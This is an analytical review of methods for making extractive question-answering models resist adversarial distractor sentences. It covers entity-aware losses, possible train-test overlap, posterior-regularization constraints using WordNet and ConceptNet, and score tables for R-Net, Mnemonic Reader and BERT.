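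loss = −log [exp(S_right) / (exp(S_right) + Σ exp(S_wrong))]

where the sum covers the wrong entities. One of their passages says that a company was founded in 1998 and acquired in 2015, and that the acquisition was completed in 2016. The question asks when the company was acquired. Suppose a model gives "2015" a score of 4, "1998" a score of 5 and "2016" a score of 3. The loss is then 1.41. Raising the score of "2015" to 7 lowers the loss to 0.14.

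The ordinary loss compares the right start and end with every position in the passage, most of which are poor candidates. The new loss compares the right answer only with its likeliest competitors. Training weights the two losses equally.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh applied this to the larger of their two ELECTRA models, after finding that a mixture of 80% ordinary SQuAD items and 20% AddSent items worked best. They also tried extra examples with negated sentences. The exact match scores were:

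| Training | SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 85.46 | 68.90 |
| 80–20 mixture | 89.97 | 88.43 |
| Mixture with extra negation examples | 90.07 | 88.93 |
| Mixture with entity loss | 90.73 | 89.89 |

The mixture alone accounts for 19.5 of the 21.0 points gained on AddSent. The version with the entity loss also added examples with swapped names and gave examples containing many entities 2.5 times the normal weight, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 1.46 points came from the loss.

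The smaller ELECTRA model benefited less clearly. The 80–20 mixture raised its AddSent score from 53.99 to 66.57 but lowered its ordinary score from 78.16 to 62.85. When AddSent items made up 30% or more of the mixture, both scores fell below those from ordinary training. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh conclude that the model was too small to learn both kinds of item.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh also added 715 distractors of other kinds, such as "Some sources cite 1887 as an alternative figure." This lowered the larger model's AddSent score from 88.43 to 86.12. Training on AddSentDiverse likewise gave a slightly lower score on AddSent than training on AddSent itself, but a far higher score when the distractors were moved. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did not test moved distractors or new fake answers, so their models may have learned the same clues as the BiDAF network that Jia and Liang retrained.

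### Possible overlap between training and test

The 89.89 may also be too high because the models may have seen the test questions in training. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh say one of their training sets contains 10,570 ordinary SQuAD examples. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD* lists exactly that number for the development set, from which Jia and Liang took AddSent's questions.

If they did train on the development set, their training data included the question, answer and original passage for every AddSent item, without the distractor. The ordinary SQuAD scores would be unreliable too. But the figure of 10,570 doesn't prove that they did, because elsewhere the paper gives it as the size of the whole mixture.

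The AddSent items raise a similar concern. The paper mentions 1,779 AddSent training examples, but Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for 'Adversarial Examples for SQuAD'* lists only a validation set, with 3,560 items. The training examples may therefore be half of the public test file. The AddSent scores for models trained on a mixture support this, because all 14 match a whole number of correct answers out of 1,780, exactly half the file. For example, 89.89% is 1,600 out of 1,780.

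The file contains several versions of most questions, so splitting it in half would not be enough to keep the training and test data separate. If a question has four versions and each is equally likely to go into either half, a version in the test half has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of sharing its passage and answer with at least one version in the training half. Keeping all versions of a question in the same half would avoid this, but the paper does not explain how the split was made.

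The smaller model's ordinary score fell sharply after training on the mixture, which would be odd if the model had practiced on the same questions. Even so, the 89.89 is weak evidence of robustness until someone repeats the experiment with separate training and test questions.

### What the negation errors measure

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report that 40.4% of the 2,089 errors they analyzed from the smaller model involved negation, which they call the model's largest weakness. That percentage covers errors of every kind, and only 20.7% of the errors were answers from a distractor. Another 30.6% were partly right answers, such as "Broncos" for "Denver Broncos", and 37.8% were other wrong phrases.

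The figure therefore doesn't show that negation makes distractors more effective. AddSent's rules change words to antonyms but do not add "not", so many of the negative words probably came from the original passages. Showing that negation causes errors would also require counting how often it occurs in questions the model answered correctly.

The extra training examples with negation raised the larger model's AddSent score by only 0.50 points, from 88.43 to 88.93. This result is also inconclusive, because either the mixture had already fixed most of the problem or negation was not causing many of the errors.

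## Entity, antonym and predicate constraints on the answer

A model trained on distractors may learn to recognize how researchers built them instead of comparing the names, dates and verbs in a sentence with those in the question. Zhou and colleagues add that comparison as a separate step, after an ordinary model has computed its answer probabilities. A program compares the question with the sentence containing each candidate answer, then raises the candidate's probability if the two agree and lowers it if they disagree.

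The comparison has three parts, each of which is a constraint:

| Constraint | What it compares | Question | Near-miss sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Names, places and dates | Which is the largest city in America in 1780s? | New York is the largest city in America since 1790s. |
| Lexical | Synonyms and antonyms among other words | Which is the smallest city in America? | New York is the largest city in America. |
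| Predicate | Verbs | Who discovered *Y. pestis*? | The Black Death was caused by a variant of *Y. pestis*. |

All three are soft constraints, so a violation makes an answer less likely but doesn't forbid it.

Wang and Bansal marked synonyms and antonyms in their network's input text, and the network had to learn what the marks meant. Zhou and colleagues apply their marks to the output instead. They argue that information added at the input can fade as it passes through a network's many layers. They also argue that a fact about a pair of words, such as "1790s" differing from "1780s", is more useful than a label identifying each as a date.

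The scores depend on the answer sentence, not the exact span, so every span in a sentence gets the same adjustment. This helps the model choose between sentences, which is where distractors mislead it, but not between spans within a sentence.

### Pairing the words

The method first uses two language-processing programs, NLTK and spaCy, to label each word with its part of speech and, for names and dates, its entity type. It discards some kinds of word, including pronouns, cardinal numbers and particles such as "up" in "set up". The remaining words go into three groups:

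- Entities go into an entity set.
- Adjectives, adverbs and nouns go into a word set. Neighboring nouns with the same label become one phrase, such as "train station".
- Verbs form a sequence in their original order.

The program pairs every item in the question's entity set with every item in the sentence's entity set, and does the same with the word sets. Each pair then goes through these tests in order:

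| Test | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The items have different parts of speech or entity types | Discard | "hot" and "city" |
| Fewer than three words near one item also occur near the other | Discard | – |
| The items are identical, are synonyms in WordNet, or have a link such as IsA or RelatedTo in ConceptNet | +1 | "prizes" and "awards" |
| One entity is the other's initials | +1 | "United States" and "U.S." |
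| The items differ only by a negative prefix | −1 | "possible" and "impossible" |
| The items are antonyms in WordNet, or ConceptNet has a negative link between them | −1 | "large" and "small" |
| Two entities differ and no earlier test matched them | −1 | "Prussia" and "Warsaw" |

ConceptNet is a database of links between words and phrases, drawn from Wiktionary, WordNet and other sources. The context test uses a window of ten words around each item. It is meant to remove pairs that have the same type but play unrelated roles in their sentences.

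The last test treats names differently from ordinary words. No database lists every pair of names that refer to different things, so the program treats two names as different unless it finds evidence that they match. It treats two ordinary words as different only if it finds evidence that they differ. If none of the tests applies to such a pair, the pair appears to get no mark.

### Weighting the pairs

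Some pairs matter more than others. For a question about the 1780s, the date should count for more than a detail that the question mentions in passing. The entity score is therefore a weighted sum:

f₁(x, y) = Σₖ αₖ μₖ

Here x is the question, y is the candidate answer, μₖ is the mark of pair k (+1 or −1) and αₖ is its weight. The lexical score f₂ has the same form, with pairs from the word sets.

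A small attention network calculates the weights. It represents each word by a vector of 300 numbers and gives question word i a raw score of

Σⱼ yⱼᵀ W xᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector of that word, yⱼ is the vector of word j in the answer sentence, and W is a 300 × 300 table of learned numbers. Softmax turns the raw scores into shares that sum to 1 over the question. The network calculates shares for the answer sentence in the same way, with the two texts exchanged. A pair's weight is the share of its question words plus the share of its sentence words.

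Suppose "America" gets 20% of the attention in the question and 20% in the answer sentence. The pair's weight is then 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Softmax shares are always positive, so the network can reduce the effect of a wrong mark but can't reverse it.

In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a near-miss sentence contains the candidate answer "1313". Their program marks "Prussia" and "Warsaw" as different, and the network gives this pair the most weight. This makes the entity score negative, which lowers the probability of "1313". In another example, a reworded sentence gets a positive lexical score from the marks for two word pairs, "television" and "TV", and "prizes" and "awards".

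### Comparing the verbs

Verbs don't get marks, because Zhou and colleagues found it hard to write a rule for when two sequences of verbs mean the same thing. A rule could handle "open" and "close", which are antonyms in WordNet. But "discovered" and "caused" are not antonyms, even though a sentence about what a bacterium caused doesn't answer a question about who discovered it. Different verbs can also describe the same event, as "move" and "leave" do in the Tesla example.

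A learned network compares the verbs instead. An LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, turns the question's verbs into a vector oₓ of 100 numbers and the sentence's verbs into a vector o_y of the same length. The predicate score is

f₃(x, y) = tanh(W₃[oₓ; o_y; oₓ − o_y; oₓ ∗ o_y] + b₃)

The square brackets join the two verb vectors, their difference and their element-by-element product into a list of 400 numbers. The network multiplies each number by a learned weight from W₃, sums the results and adds a learned constant, b₃. The tanh function then compresses the total to a score between −1 and 1. Training raises the score for sentences that answer the question and lowers it for those that don't.

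The method therefore combines fixed and learned parts:

| Part | Fixed or learned |
|---|---|
| Which entities and words to pair | Fixed rules |
| The mark of each pair, +1 or −1 | Fixed rules and databases |
| The weight of each pair | Learned |
| The predicate score | Learned |
| The importance of each constraint, λ | Learned |
| The overall strength of the constraints, C | Fixed at 1 |

The predicate constraint depends most on its training data, because no database lists which verbs match. If every training example with a different verb also had a different name, the data would do little to train the network to compare verbs alone.

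### The adjusted probabilities

The three scores change the base model's probabilities as follows:

q(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(C Σ_l λ_l f_l(x, y)) / Z

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p(y\|x) | The base model's probability for answer y |
| q(y\|x) | The adjusted probability |
| f_l(x, y) | The score from constraint l: entity (1), lexical (2) or predicate (3) |
| λ_l | The importance of constraint l |
| C | The overall strength of the constraints |
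| Z | The total that makes the adjusted probabilities sum to 1 |

The exponential keeps every probability positive. A total score of 0 multiplies the base probability by 1, a score of +1 multiplies it by about 2.72, and a score of −1 multiplies it by about 0.37. Dividing by Z then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

This formula comes from posterior regularization, which Ganchev, Graça and colleagues developed in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models* (2010) for models that learn from little or no labeled data. One of their examples is a program that labels parts of speech. Every sentence should contain a verb, so they require the expected number of verbs across all possible labelings to be at least one. A program that gives half the probability to a labeling with two verbs and half to a labeling with no verbs would satisfy this constraint.

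In question answering, the goal is to find probabilities q that give high scores to the likely answers while staying close to the base model's probabilities p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise. Let S(y) = C Σ_l λ_l f_l(x, y) be the total score of answer y. The best q minimizes

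KL(q‖p) − Σ_y q(y) S(y)

The first term is the penalty for departing from the base model, and the second is the average score. *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) uses the same objective to control programs that generate images and text. Solving this objective takes three steps.

1. Since S(y) is the logarithm of exp(S(y)), the two terms combine into Σ_y q(y) log[q(y) / (p(y) exp(S(y)))].
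2. Let Z be the sum of p(y) exp(S(y)) over all answers, and let q\*(y) = p(y) exp(S(y)) / Z. The denominator in step 1 is then Z q\*(y).
3. The objective becomes KL(q‖q\*) − log Z. Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is lowest, at zero, when q = q\*.

The adjusted probabilities in the formula are therefore the best compromise between the base model and the constraints. A larger C gives the constraints more weight, and C = 0 leaves the base model's probabilities unchanged.

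### America's largest city in the 1780s

The New York sentence in the table of constraints comes from Zhou and colleagues' passage. The passage's other sentence is "While in 1780s, Philadelphia had the most population in U.S." If the question asks about the 1780s, the answer is Philadelphia, but a model that treats the two decades as the same will answer "New York".

Suppose the base model gives New York a probability of 0.6, Philadelphia 0.3 and no answer 0.1. Suppose also that the attention network gives the pair of countries a weight of 0.4 and the pair of dates a weight of 0.6. These numbers are invented. The entity scores are:

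| Answer sentence | Countries | Dates | Entity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | America = America: +0.4 | 1780s ≠ 1790s: −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Philadelphia | America = U.S.: +0.4 | 1780s = 1780s: +0.6 | +1.0 |

"No answer" has no answer sentence to compare with the question. The paper doesn't give its score, so this example assumes 0. With C = λ = 1 and only the entity constraint, the calculation is:

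| Answer | Base probability | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.6 | exp(−0.2) = 0.819 | 0.491 | 0.35 |
| Philadelphia | 0.3 | exp(1) = 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.58 |
| No answer | 0.1 | exp(0) = 1 | 0.100 | 0.07 |

The products sum to Z = 1.407, and dividing by that gives the last column. Philadelphia is now the most likely answer.

Comparing this result with two alternatives shows the compromise that the formula makes:

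| Probabilities | KL divergence from the base model | Average score | Divergence minus score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Adjusted by the formula | 0.17 | 0.51 | −0.34 |
| Philadelphia certain | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Certainty about Philadelphia would give the highest average score, but it departs too far from the base model to be worthwhile.

Philadelphia overtakes New York because the gap between their constraint scores, 1.2, is larger than log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. A more confident base model would be harder to correct. If it gave New York 0.90 and Philadelphia 0.05, the gap would have to exceed log(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, so the same constraint scores would leave New York in first place.

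### Rewarding agreement

The result also depends on the formula rewarding agreement as well as penalizing disagreement. *Robust Reading Comprehension* gives each constraint a slack variable ξ, which measures its average shortfall. Each unit of shortfall adds C to the quantity being minimized. The paper sets no lower limit on ξ, so when a constraint is more than satisfied, ξ becomes negative and lowers that quantity. This reduction produces the average score in the derivation.

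Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), in *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, do require ξ to be at least zero. Under one of their rules, a review of the form "A but B" should have the same overall sentiment as B. The rule's truth value is between 0 and 1, so its shortfall from 1 is never negative, and the requirement on ξ doesn't change the formula.

With scores that can be positive or negative, the limit would matter. The base model's average score in the city example is already positive:

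0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.18

The constraint would therefore count as satisfied, and New York would keep its probability of 0.6, because Philadelphia's high score would offset New York's violation in the average.

The rules for sentiment were also much stricter than those for question answering. Hu, Ma and colleagues set C to 6, so breaking a rule completely multiplied a prediction by exp(−6), or about 0.0025, before rescaling. They could also make a rule absolute by giving it infinite importance. In question answering, a score of −1 reduces an answer's weight by less than two-thirds when C and λ are both 1.

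### When matches outweigh a mismatch

A weighted sum can let a right date make up for a wrong country, much as the word-matching score did in the Tesla example.

The passage doesn't answer the version of the question that asks about Canada in the 1790s. With the same weights as before, the New York sentence loses 0.4 for the wrong country but gains 0.6 for the right date, so its score is +0.2. The Philadelphia sentence has the wrong country and the wrong date, so it scores −1. If the base probabilities are also the same, the probability of New York rises from 0.60 to 0.78, although the model should abstain.

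The attention network might learn to give the country more weight, but that alone may not be enough to make the model abstain. Even if New York scored −1, its product would be 0.6 × 0.37 = 0.22, still more than the 0.10 for no answer. The model would abstain only if the entity constraint had a larger λ, the other constraints also penalized New York, or the base model started with a higher probability of no answer.

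The lexical constraint may even make matters worse, because it counts identical words as matches. The New York sentence repeats "largest" and "city" from the question, while the Philadelphia sentence uses neither. In the 1780s example, if λ were 1 for both constraints and Philadelphia's lexical score were 0, a lexical score above about 0.51 for the New York sentence would make New York the top answer again. AddSent distractors keep most of the question's words, so the constraint can raise their scores in the same way.

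The predicate constraint could add to this problem. The question and the New York sentence both use "is", while the Philadelphia sentence uses "had". A network that favored identical verbs would favor New York, even though "had the most population" means nearly the same as "is the largest".

Training can reduce these effects by lowering the weights of words that distractors often copy. The rules alone don't prevent them.

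### Loose links in ConceptNet

The test for matching words accepts ConceptNet's RelatedTo link, which is much looser than synonymy. ConceptNet's *Relations* page describes RelatedTo as the database's most general link, for terms with some positive connection that the data doesn't identify, such as "learn" and "erudition".

Opposites often have such a connection. ConceptNet's *en coldness (n)* page lists "heat" as both a related term and an antonym. The program tests for a match first, so it would mark "coldness" and "heat" +1 without checking whether they are antonyms. A near-miss sentence about heat would then gain probability as an answer to a question about coldness. The *en small screen* page also lists "big screen" in both ways, though the program would split that phrase into an adjective and a noun before comparing it.

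According to the page on relations, people consider two things opposites only if they are otherwise quite similar, which explains the overlap. Testing for antonyms before RelatedTo links would fix these cases.

Names can have the same problem. ConceptNet's *en america (n)* page gives "United States" as a synonym of "America", which is the link the example needs, but it also lists "South America" as a related term. If spaCy gave both names the same entity type, a sentence about South America would count as a match for a question about the United States.

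The IsA link causes subtler errors. Every car is a vehicle, so a sentence about cars may answer a question about vehicles, but a sentence about vehicles in general may not answer a question about cars. The published rules don't mention the direction of the link. Zhou and colleagues use the link between "1790s" and "nineties" to recognize a reworded date, but "nineties" fits the 1890s equally well.

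ConceptNet's negative links do little to correct these errors. The only ones with data record what something does not desire, is not used for, is not capable of, or does not have as a property. None of them marks two words as different in meaning. ConceptNet's DistinctFrom link is more suitable because it connects pairs such as "red" and "blue" or "August" and "September", but it doesn't appear in the published rules. ConceptNet's own antonym link doesn't appear there either, and the rules rely on WordNet for antonyms.

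### Lost dates and pronouns

The program discards words labeled as cardinal numbers, and a year such as "1880" normally has that label. This rule comes before the one that adds names and dates to the entity set. If the program applies the rules in that order, it discards many dates before it can compare them.

The city example would then fail, because without the dates, the country is the only match in each sentence. Both sentences would score +0.4, and New York would stay twice as likely as Philadelphia. Losing the dates would also matter for AddSent distractors that change a date or number.

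The program may not work this way, because Zhou and colleagues give several examples in which it compares dates. A decade such as "1790s" may be labeled as a plural noun, and the program may check for entities before it discards numbers, although the published list has the opposite order.

Pronouns are a clearer problem, because they usually have no entity type that could save them. Consider an invented question, "When did Ann Lee open the museum?", and two sentences from a passage about her:

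- "She opened the museum in 1998."
- "Ann Lee closed the museum in 2005."

The program discards "She", so the true answer sentence has no entity pair and its entity score is 0. The near-miss sentence repeats the name and gets a positive score. If the base model gives "1998" a probability of 0.5 and "2005" a probability of 0.4, an entity score of 0.5 for the second sentence is enough to reverse them:

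0.5 × exp(0) = 0.50, and 0.4 × exp(0.5) = 0.66

The predicate network could correct the error if it has learned that "opened" and "closed" describe different events. The lexical constraint can't, because its antonym test doesn't cover verbs. Replacing pronouns with the names they refer to would avoid the problem, as long as the names were correct.

A soft constraint at least keeps the true answer among the candidates. A hard rule that required the name "Ann Lee" in the answer sentence would exclude "1998".

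### Contexts that share too few words

The context test can discard the pairs that identify a paraphrase. The question about the 1780s and the Philadelphia sentence share only the words "in", "the" and "1780s". The two countries pass the test only if the windows around them include all three. The two dates pass only if "1780s" also counts as part of its own context. If the program ignores common words such as "in" and "the", both pairs fail.

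If they do fail, the Philadelphia sentence scores 0 instead of +1, while the New York sentence still scores −0.2. The adjusted probabilities are then 0.55 for New York, 0.34 for Philadelphia and 0.11 for no answer. The program therefore picks New York, the near miss, even though it correctly identified that sentence's date as wrong.

The New York sentence passes the context test easily because it repeats so much of the question. Because of this test, the constraints are most informative about sentences that resemble the question. The test helps the constraints penalize a near miss with the wrong name, but a true answer may get no credit for having the right name if its sentence is worded differently from the question.

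### Several names in one sentence

The program pairs every entity in the question with every entity of the same type in the sentence, so it can compare entities that were never meant to match. For example, it pairs "Prussia", a country, with "Warsaw", a city. It could likewise compare "America" in the question with "New York" in the answer sentence and mark them as different. But any answer to "Which city in America?" has to differ from "America", so this mark doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. Zhou and colleagues don't list such a pair in their example, and their program may leave the candidate answer out of the comparison.

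A sentence with several dates causes a similar difficulty. In the SQuAD 2.0 question about the name of a 1937 treaty, the tempting answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. Both dates are in the same sentence, so the question's date matches one of them, but the program has no rule for deciding which date belongs to the candidate answer.

The constraints also don't account for the roles names play. Suppose the question is "Who hired Ann?" and the passage says "Ann hired Ben." The constraints favor this sentence because the name and the verb both match, even though it says whom Ann hired, not who hired her.

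### Words without a partner

Comparing pairs of words can miss a word that has no counterpart in the other text. One SQuAD 2.0 question asks about pharmacy functions that have "never" been outsourced. The program can put "never" in the question's word set, but the passage has no antonym to pair with it. The verb network also misses "never" because its input contains only verbs. The same can happen with a condition such as "unconditionally", which reverses the meaning of the question about BSkyB's free service.

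Discarding particles also reduces both "set up" and "set off" to "set", so the predicate network can't distinguish starting a company from starting on a journey.

### How often the rules failed

Zhou and colleagues examined 100 of their model's errors by hand and gave each a main cause:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| The program missed verbs, adjectives or other basic words, leaving nothing to compare | 28 |
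| It failed to group words into an entity, such as "15 June 1520" | 31 |
| It found a pair but gave it the wrong relationship | 12 |
| The model itself was at fault | 29 |

Wrong relationships, which include any errors caused by loose ConceptNet links, account for only 12 of the 100. Failures to extract the right words and entities account for 59. For example, the program did not recognize "be colonized" as a verb or "Doctor Who" as a name. It also failed to compare "history" with "historical", because one is a noun and the other an adjective.

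Discarding the day and the year as cardinal numbers would explain why the program failed to group "15 June 1520", though Zhou and colleagues attribute the failure to the language-processing tools and a lack of rules. Better extraction might not have corrected all 59 answers, because the constraints might still have been too weak to overcome the base model's preference, and it would also have produced more matches for near-miss sentences.

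## How the constrained models are trained and what they gained

Zhou and colleagues train the base model, the constraint networks and the weights λ together. They compare the constrained models with models given ordinary training on SQuAD questions and models trained on a mixture that includes distractors. The constrained models have the best average scores, but most of their improvement on distractors comes from training on the mixture. The scores also leave out unanswerable questions, so it remains unknown whether the constraints help a model abstain.

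### The training loop

Zhou and colleagues first train the base model in the ordinary way. They then repeat four steps on small batches of questions:

| Step | What changes | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adjust the probabilities | Nothing | Compute q from the base model's probabilities p and the current constraint scores |
| 2. Update the base model | The base model's parameters | Make the right answer more likely, and imitate q slightly |
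| 3. Update the constraint networks | The attention and verb networks | Bring the total score near +1 for sentences that answer the question and near −1 for others |
| 4. Update λ | The importance of each constraint | Raise the adjusted probability of the right answer |

Step 2 changes the base model so as to increase

log p(right answer) + β Σ_y q(y) log p(y)

The part before the plus sign is the usual training objective. The imitation term after it rewards the base model for matching the adjusted probabilities.

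Zhou and colleagues set β to 0.005, which gives the imitation term very little influence. In the invented example about America's largest city in the 1780s, the base model gave Philadelphia a probability of 0.30 and the constraints raised it to 0.58. If the model has one score per answer, the usual objective pushes Philadelphia's score up with a gradient of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and the imitation term adds 0.005 × (0.58 − 0.30) = 0.0014.

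Step 3 minimizes the squared difference between each sentence's total score and its target. In the same example, the New York sentence scores −0.2 with weights of 0.4 for the countries and 0.6 for the dates. Its target is −1, so the squared error is 0.64. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would give a score of −0.8 and an error of 0.04. The Philadelphia sentence matches on both points, so it scores +1 with either set of weights. Training on items like this one therefore makes the attention network give dates more weight.

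The targets also limit how large a mistake the constraints can correct. If the right sentence scores exactly +1 and the near miss −1, the adjustment raises the right sentence's probability relative to the near miss's by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the base model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.90 and the right one 0.05, a ratio of 18, the constrained model would still return the wrong answer.

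Step 4 can stretch this limit. The adjusted probability of the right answer changes with λ_l, the weight of constraint l, at a rate of

C q(right) × [f_l(right) − Σ_y q(y) f_l(y)]

The weight therefore grows whenever the right answer's sentence scores above the average. For the entity constraint in the 1780s example, the rate is 0.58 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.28. A larger λ pushes the total scores beyond ±1, and step 3 then pulls them back.

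### From unlabeled text to learned constraints

The loop is based on Ganchev and colleagues' algorithm for learning without labels. Their algorithm alternates between finding the probabilities q closest to the model's that satisfy the constraints, and refitting the model to q. They proved that a round of these steps never lowers the overall objective. The proof doesn't cover Zhou and colleagues' loop, where the constraints change during training and have a separate objective.

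Hu, Ma and colleagues trained a neural network, which they call the student, to imitate q, the teacher, while also learning from labeled examples. The student initially learns mostly from the labels, and the weight on imitation rises during training. In their work on sentiment, this weight passes one half after 14 iterations. When they labeled names in text, it could reach 0.9, which gives imitation nine times the weight of the labels, while Zhou and colleagues' β gives it one two-hundredth of the labels' weight.

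Hu, Ma and colleagues had to write their rules in full and choose the weights by hand. In *Deep Neural Networks with Massive Learned Knowledge*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2016) adjust both the rules and the weights during training. One of their systems has more than 3,000 rules about words that follow a negation, such as "good" after "not", and training sets the weight of each rule.

Zhou and colleagues adapted this algorithm but fit the constraints only to the targets of +1 and −1. The 2016 version trains them partly on the labels and partly to imitate q.

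### Language tools at test time

The finished system returns the answer with the highest adjusted probability, so for every new question it must run NLTK and spaCy, look up word pairs in WordNet and ConceptNet, and score each candidate's sentence. With β at 0.005, the base model has probably learned too little from the constraints to work well without them, but Zhou and colleagues don't report scores for the base model alone after this training.

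Hu, Ma and colleagues did make that comparison, using their "A but B" rule for sentiment. The accuracies on a standard set of movie reviews were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.2% |
| Ordinary network, with the rule added after training | 87.9% |
| Student, without the rule at test time | 88.8% |
| Teacher, with the rule at test time | 89.3% |

The student kept most of the benefit without needing the rule. Adding the rule only after training helped much less. Zhou and colleagues use a small β, which makes their method similar to adding the rule after training, except that it also trains the constraints. With a larger β, the base model might therefore learn more of the linguistic knowledge, but it might also learn the constraints' mistakes.

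A later method needs no outside tools because the model predicts the constraint score itself. *Event Knowledge Incorporation with Posterior Regularization for Event-Centric Question Answering* (Lu, Pergola and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to questions about events in the news, such as what caused a tram service to be suspended. In training, a sentence's target score is +1 if it contains an event that annotators marked as part of the answer, and −1 if it doesn't. RoBERTa learns to predict this score from its own word vectors, then multiplies the probability of each word in the sentence by the exponential of the score.

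The gains were modest. On the ESTER dataset, F1 rose from 73.7 to 74.0. The share of questions whose top answer contained the right event rose from 77.4% to 81.7%, or about 13 more of the 301 development questions. On TORQUE, which asks about the order of events, F1 rose from 75.8 to 76.2. Withholding the event annotations at test time lowered the 81.7% on ESTER only slightly, to 80.8%.

However, a score that RoBERTa predicts from its own vectors is not an independent check. If those vectors barely distinguish "America" from "Canada", the score may not either. Lu and colleagues did not test their models on distractors.

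### The mixed test set

Zhou and colleagues wanted to test overstability and oversensitivity together, and found no dataset that covered both. They built one from three kinds of item:

| Kind | How they obtained the items | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Random sample from SQuAD 1.1 | 45,005 | 9,981 |
| Meaning-changing | AddSent distractors and SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions | 51,696 | 8,032 |
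| Meaning-preserving | Synonyms substituted in the question or answer sentence | 23,579 | 5,590 |

On the meaning-changing part of the test, they scored only items whose passage contained the answer. They don't say how many of the 8,032 items this left.

The test suits the constraints unusually well. AddSent and the lexical constraint both take their antonyms from WordNet. The meaning-preserving items replace adjectives, adverbs and noun phrases, the same kinds of word the lexical constraint compares. The constraints might do worse on distractors that people wrote freely, using opposites that WordNet doesn't list.

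The source of some meaning-changing items is also unclear. The training and test sets contain 59,728 of them. SQuAD 2.0 has 53,775 unanswerable questions, including those in its hidden test set, and the released AddSent file has 3,560 items, which makes only 57,335. Zhou and colleagues must therefore have generated extra distractors or used some items more than once. They also do not explain how they divided AddSent's items between training and test. The file contains several versions of most questions, so versions of the same question could be in both sets.

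### Scores for three models

They tested Mnemonic Reader, BERT and R-Net, another network from before BERT. "Mixture" in the table means training on all three kinds of item. The F1 scores were:

| Base model | Training | Original | Meaning-changing | Meaning-preserving | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Net | Ordinary | 74.9 | 37.9 | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| R-Net | Mixture | 68.3 | 65.6 | 63.0 | 66.1 |
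| R-Net | Mixture and constraints | 69.8 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 70.1 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Ordinary | 76.5 | 41.9 | 67.0 | 62.5 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Mixture | 69.3 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 67.8 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Mixture and constraints | 72.8 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 71.9 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 82.7 | 48.8 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| BERT | Mixture | 79.0 | 84.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| BERT | Mixture and constraints | 82.8 | 85.7 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

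Training on the mixture made Mnemonic Reader much better at resisting distractors but worse on the other two kinds of item. Adding the constraints raised all three scores, but the constrained model still scored 3.7 points lower on original questions than the model with ordinary training.

The constraints did little to help BERT resist distractors. The mixture alone raised its score on meaning-changing items by 35.3 points, and the constraints added only 1.6. They helped more on original items (3.8 points) and meaning-preserving ones (4.3 points). Their main benefit for BERT was therefore to reverse the drop that the mixture had caused on original items, returning its score there to 82.7, the same as after ordinary training.

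After training on the mixture, BERT also scored higher on passages with distractors (84.1) than on original passages (79.0), although a distractor shouldn't make a question easier. The two groups contain different questions, which may account for some of the difference. BERT may also have learned to recognize AddSent's distractors, or been trained on versions of the test questions.

Small differences in the table may be due to chance, judging by the exact match scores. On meaning-changing items, the constraints raised Mnemonic Reader's exact match score by 8.2 points but its F1 by only 3.4. They raised R-Net's exact match score by only 2.1 points but its F1 by 5.2. The constraints adjust every span in a sentence equally, so they don't obviously explain either pattern. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between repeated runs.

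### Linguistic information at the input

Zhou and colleagues applied linguistic knowledge to the output. To test that choice, they also trained R-Net and Mnemonic Reader with 74 extra numbers attached to each input word, which give properties such as the word's part of speech, its entity type and how distinctive it is. On meaning-changing items, these features lowered Mnemonic Reader's F1 score from 69.0 to 65.6, while the constraints raised it to 72.4. On meaning-preserving items, the features raised its score from 63.6 to 65.6.

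Zhou and colleagues conclude that adjusting the output works better than adding input features, but the two methods use different information. The input features describe single words, while the constraints compare pairs of words and use WordNet and ConceptNet. When Wang and Bansal marked synonym and antonym pairs at the input, their network's AddSent score rose by about two points. A fair test would compare supplying the same pairs at the input with supplying them at the output.

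### Training on one kind of change

Zhou and colleagues also trained models on only meaning-changing or only meaning-preserving items and tested them on the other kind:

| Base model | Training items | Test items | F1 without constraints | F1 with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Net | Meaning-changing | Meaning-preserving | 51.7 | 67.5 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Meaning-changing | Meaning-preserving | 52.0 | 68.4 |
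| BERT | Meaning-changing | Meaning-preserving | 26.4 | 66.1 |
| R-Net | Meaning-preserving | Meaning-changing | 33.4 | 49.5 |
| Mnemonic Reader | Meaning-preserving | Meaning-changing | 35.5 | 55.9 |
| BERT | Meaning-preserving | Meaning-changing | 48.8 | 77.2 |

When BERT trained only on meaning-changing items, the constraints raised its score on meaning-preserving ones from 26.4 to 66.1, a much larger change than they made after training on the mixture. This recovered most of the drop from the 73.1 it reached with ordinary training.

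The lower half of the table is better evidence that the constraints compare meanings. These models weren't trained on distractors, so they couldn't have learned AddSent's patterns from them. BERT still gained 28.4 points from the constraints, and the older networks gained 16.1 and 20.4. The fixed rules can mark a changed name or a WordNet antonym even if no training item contains one. Their close match to AddSent's rules probably helped.

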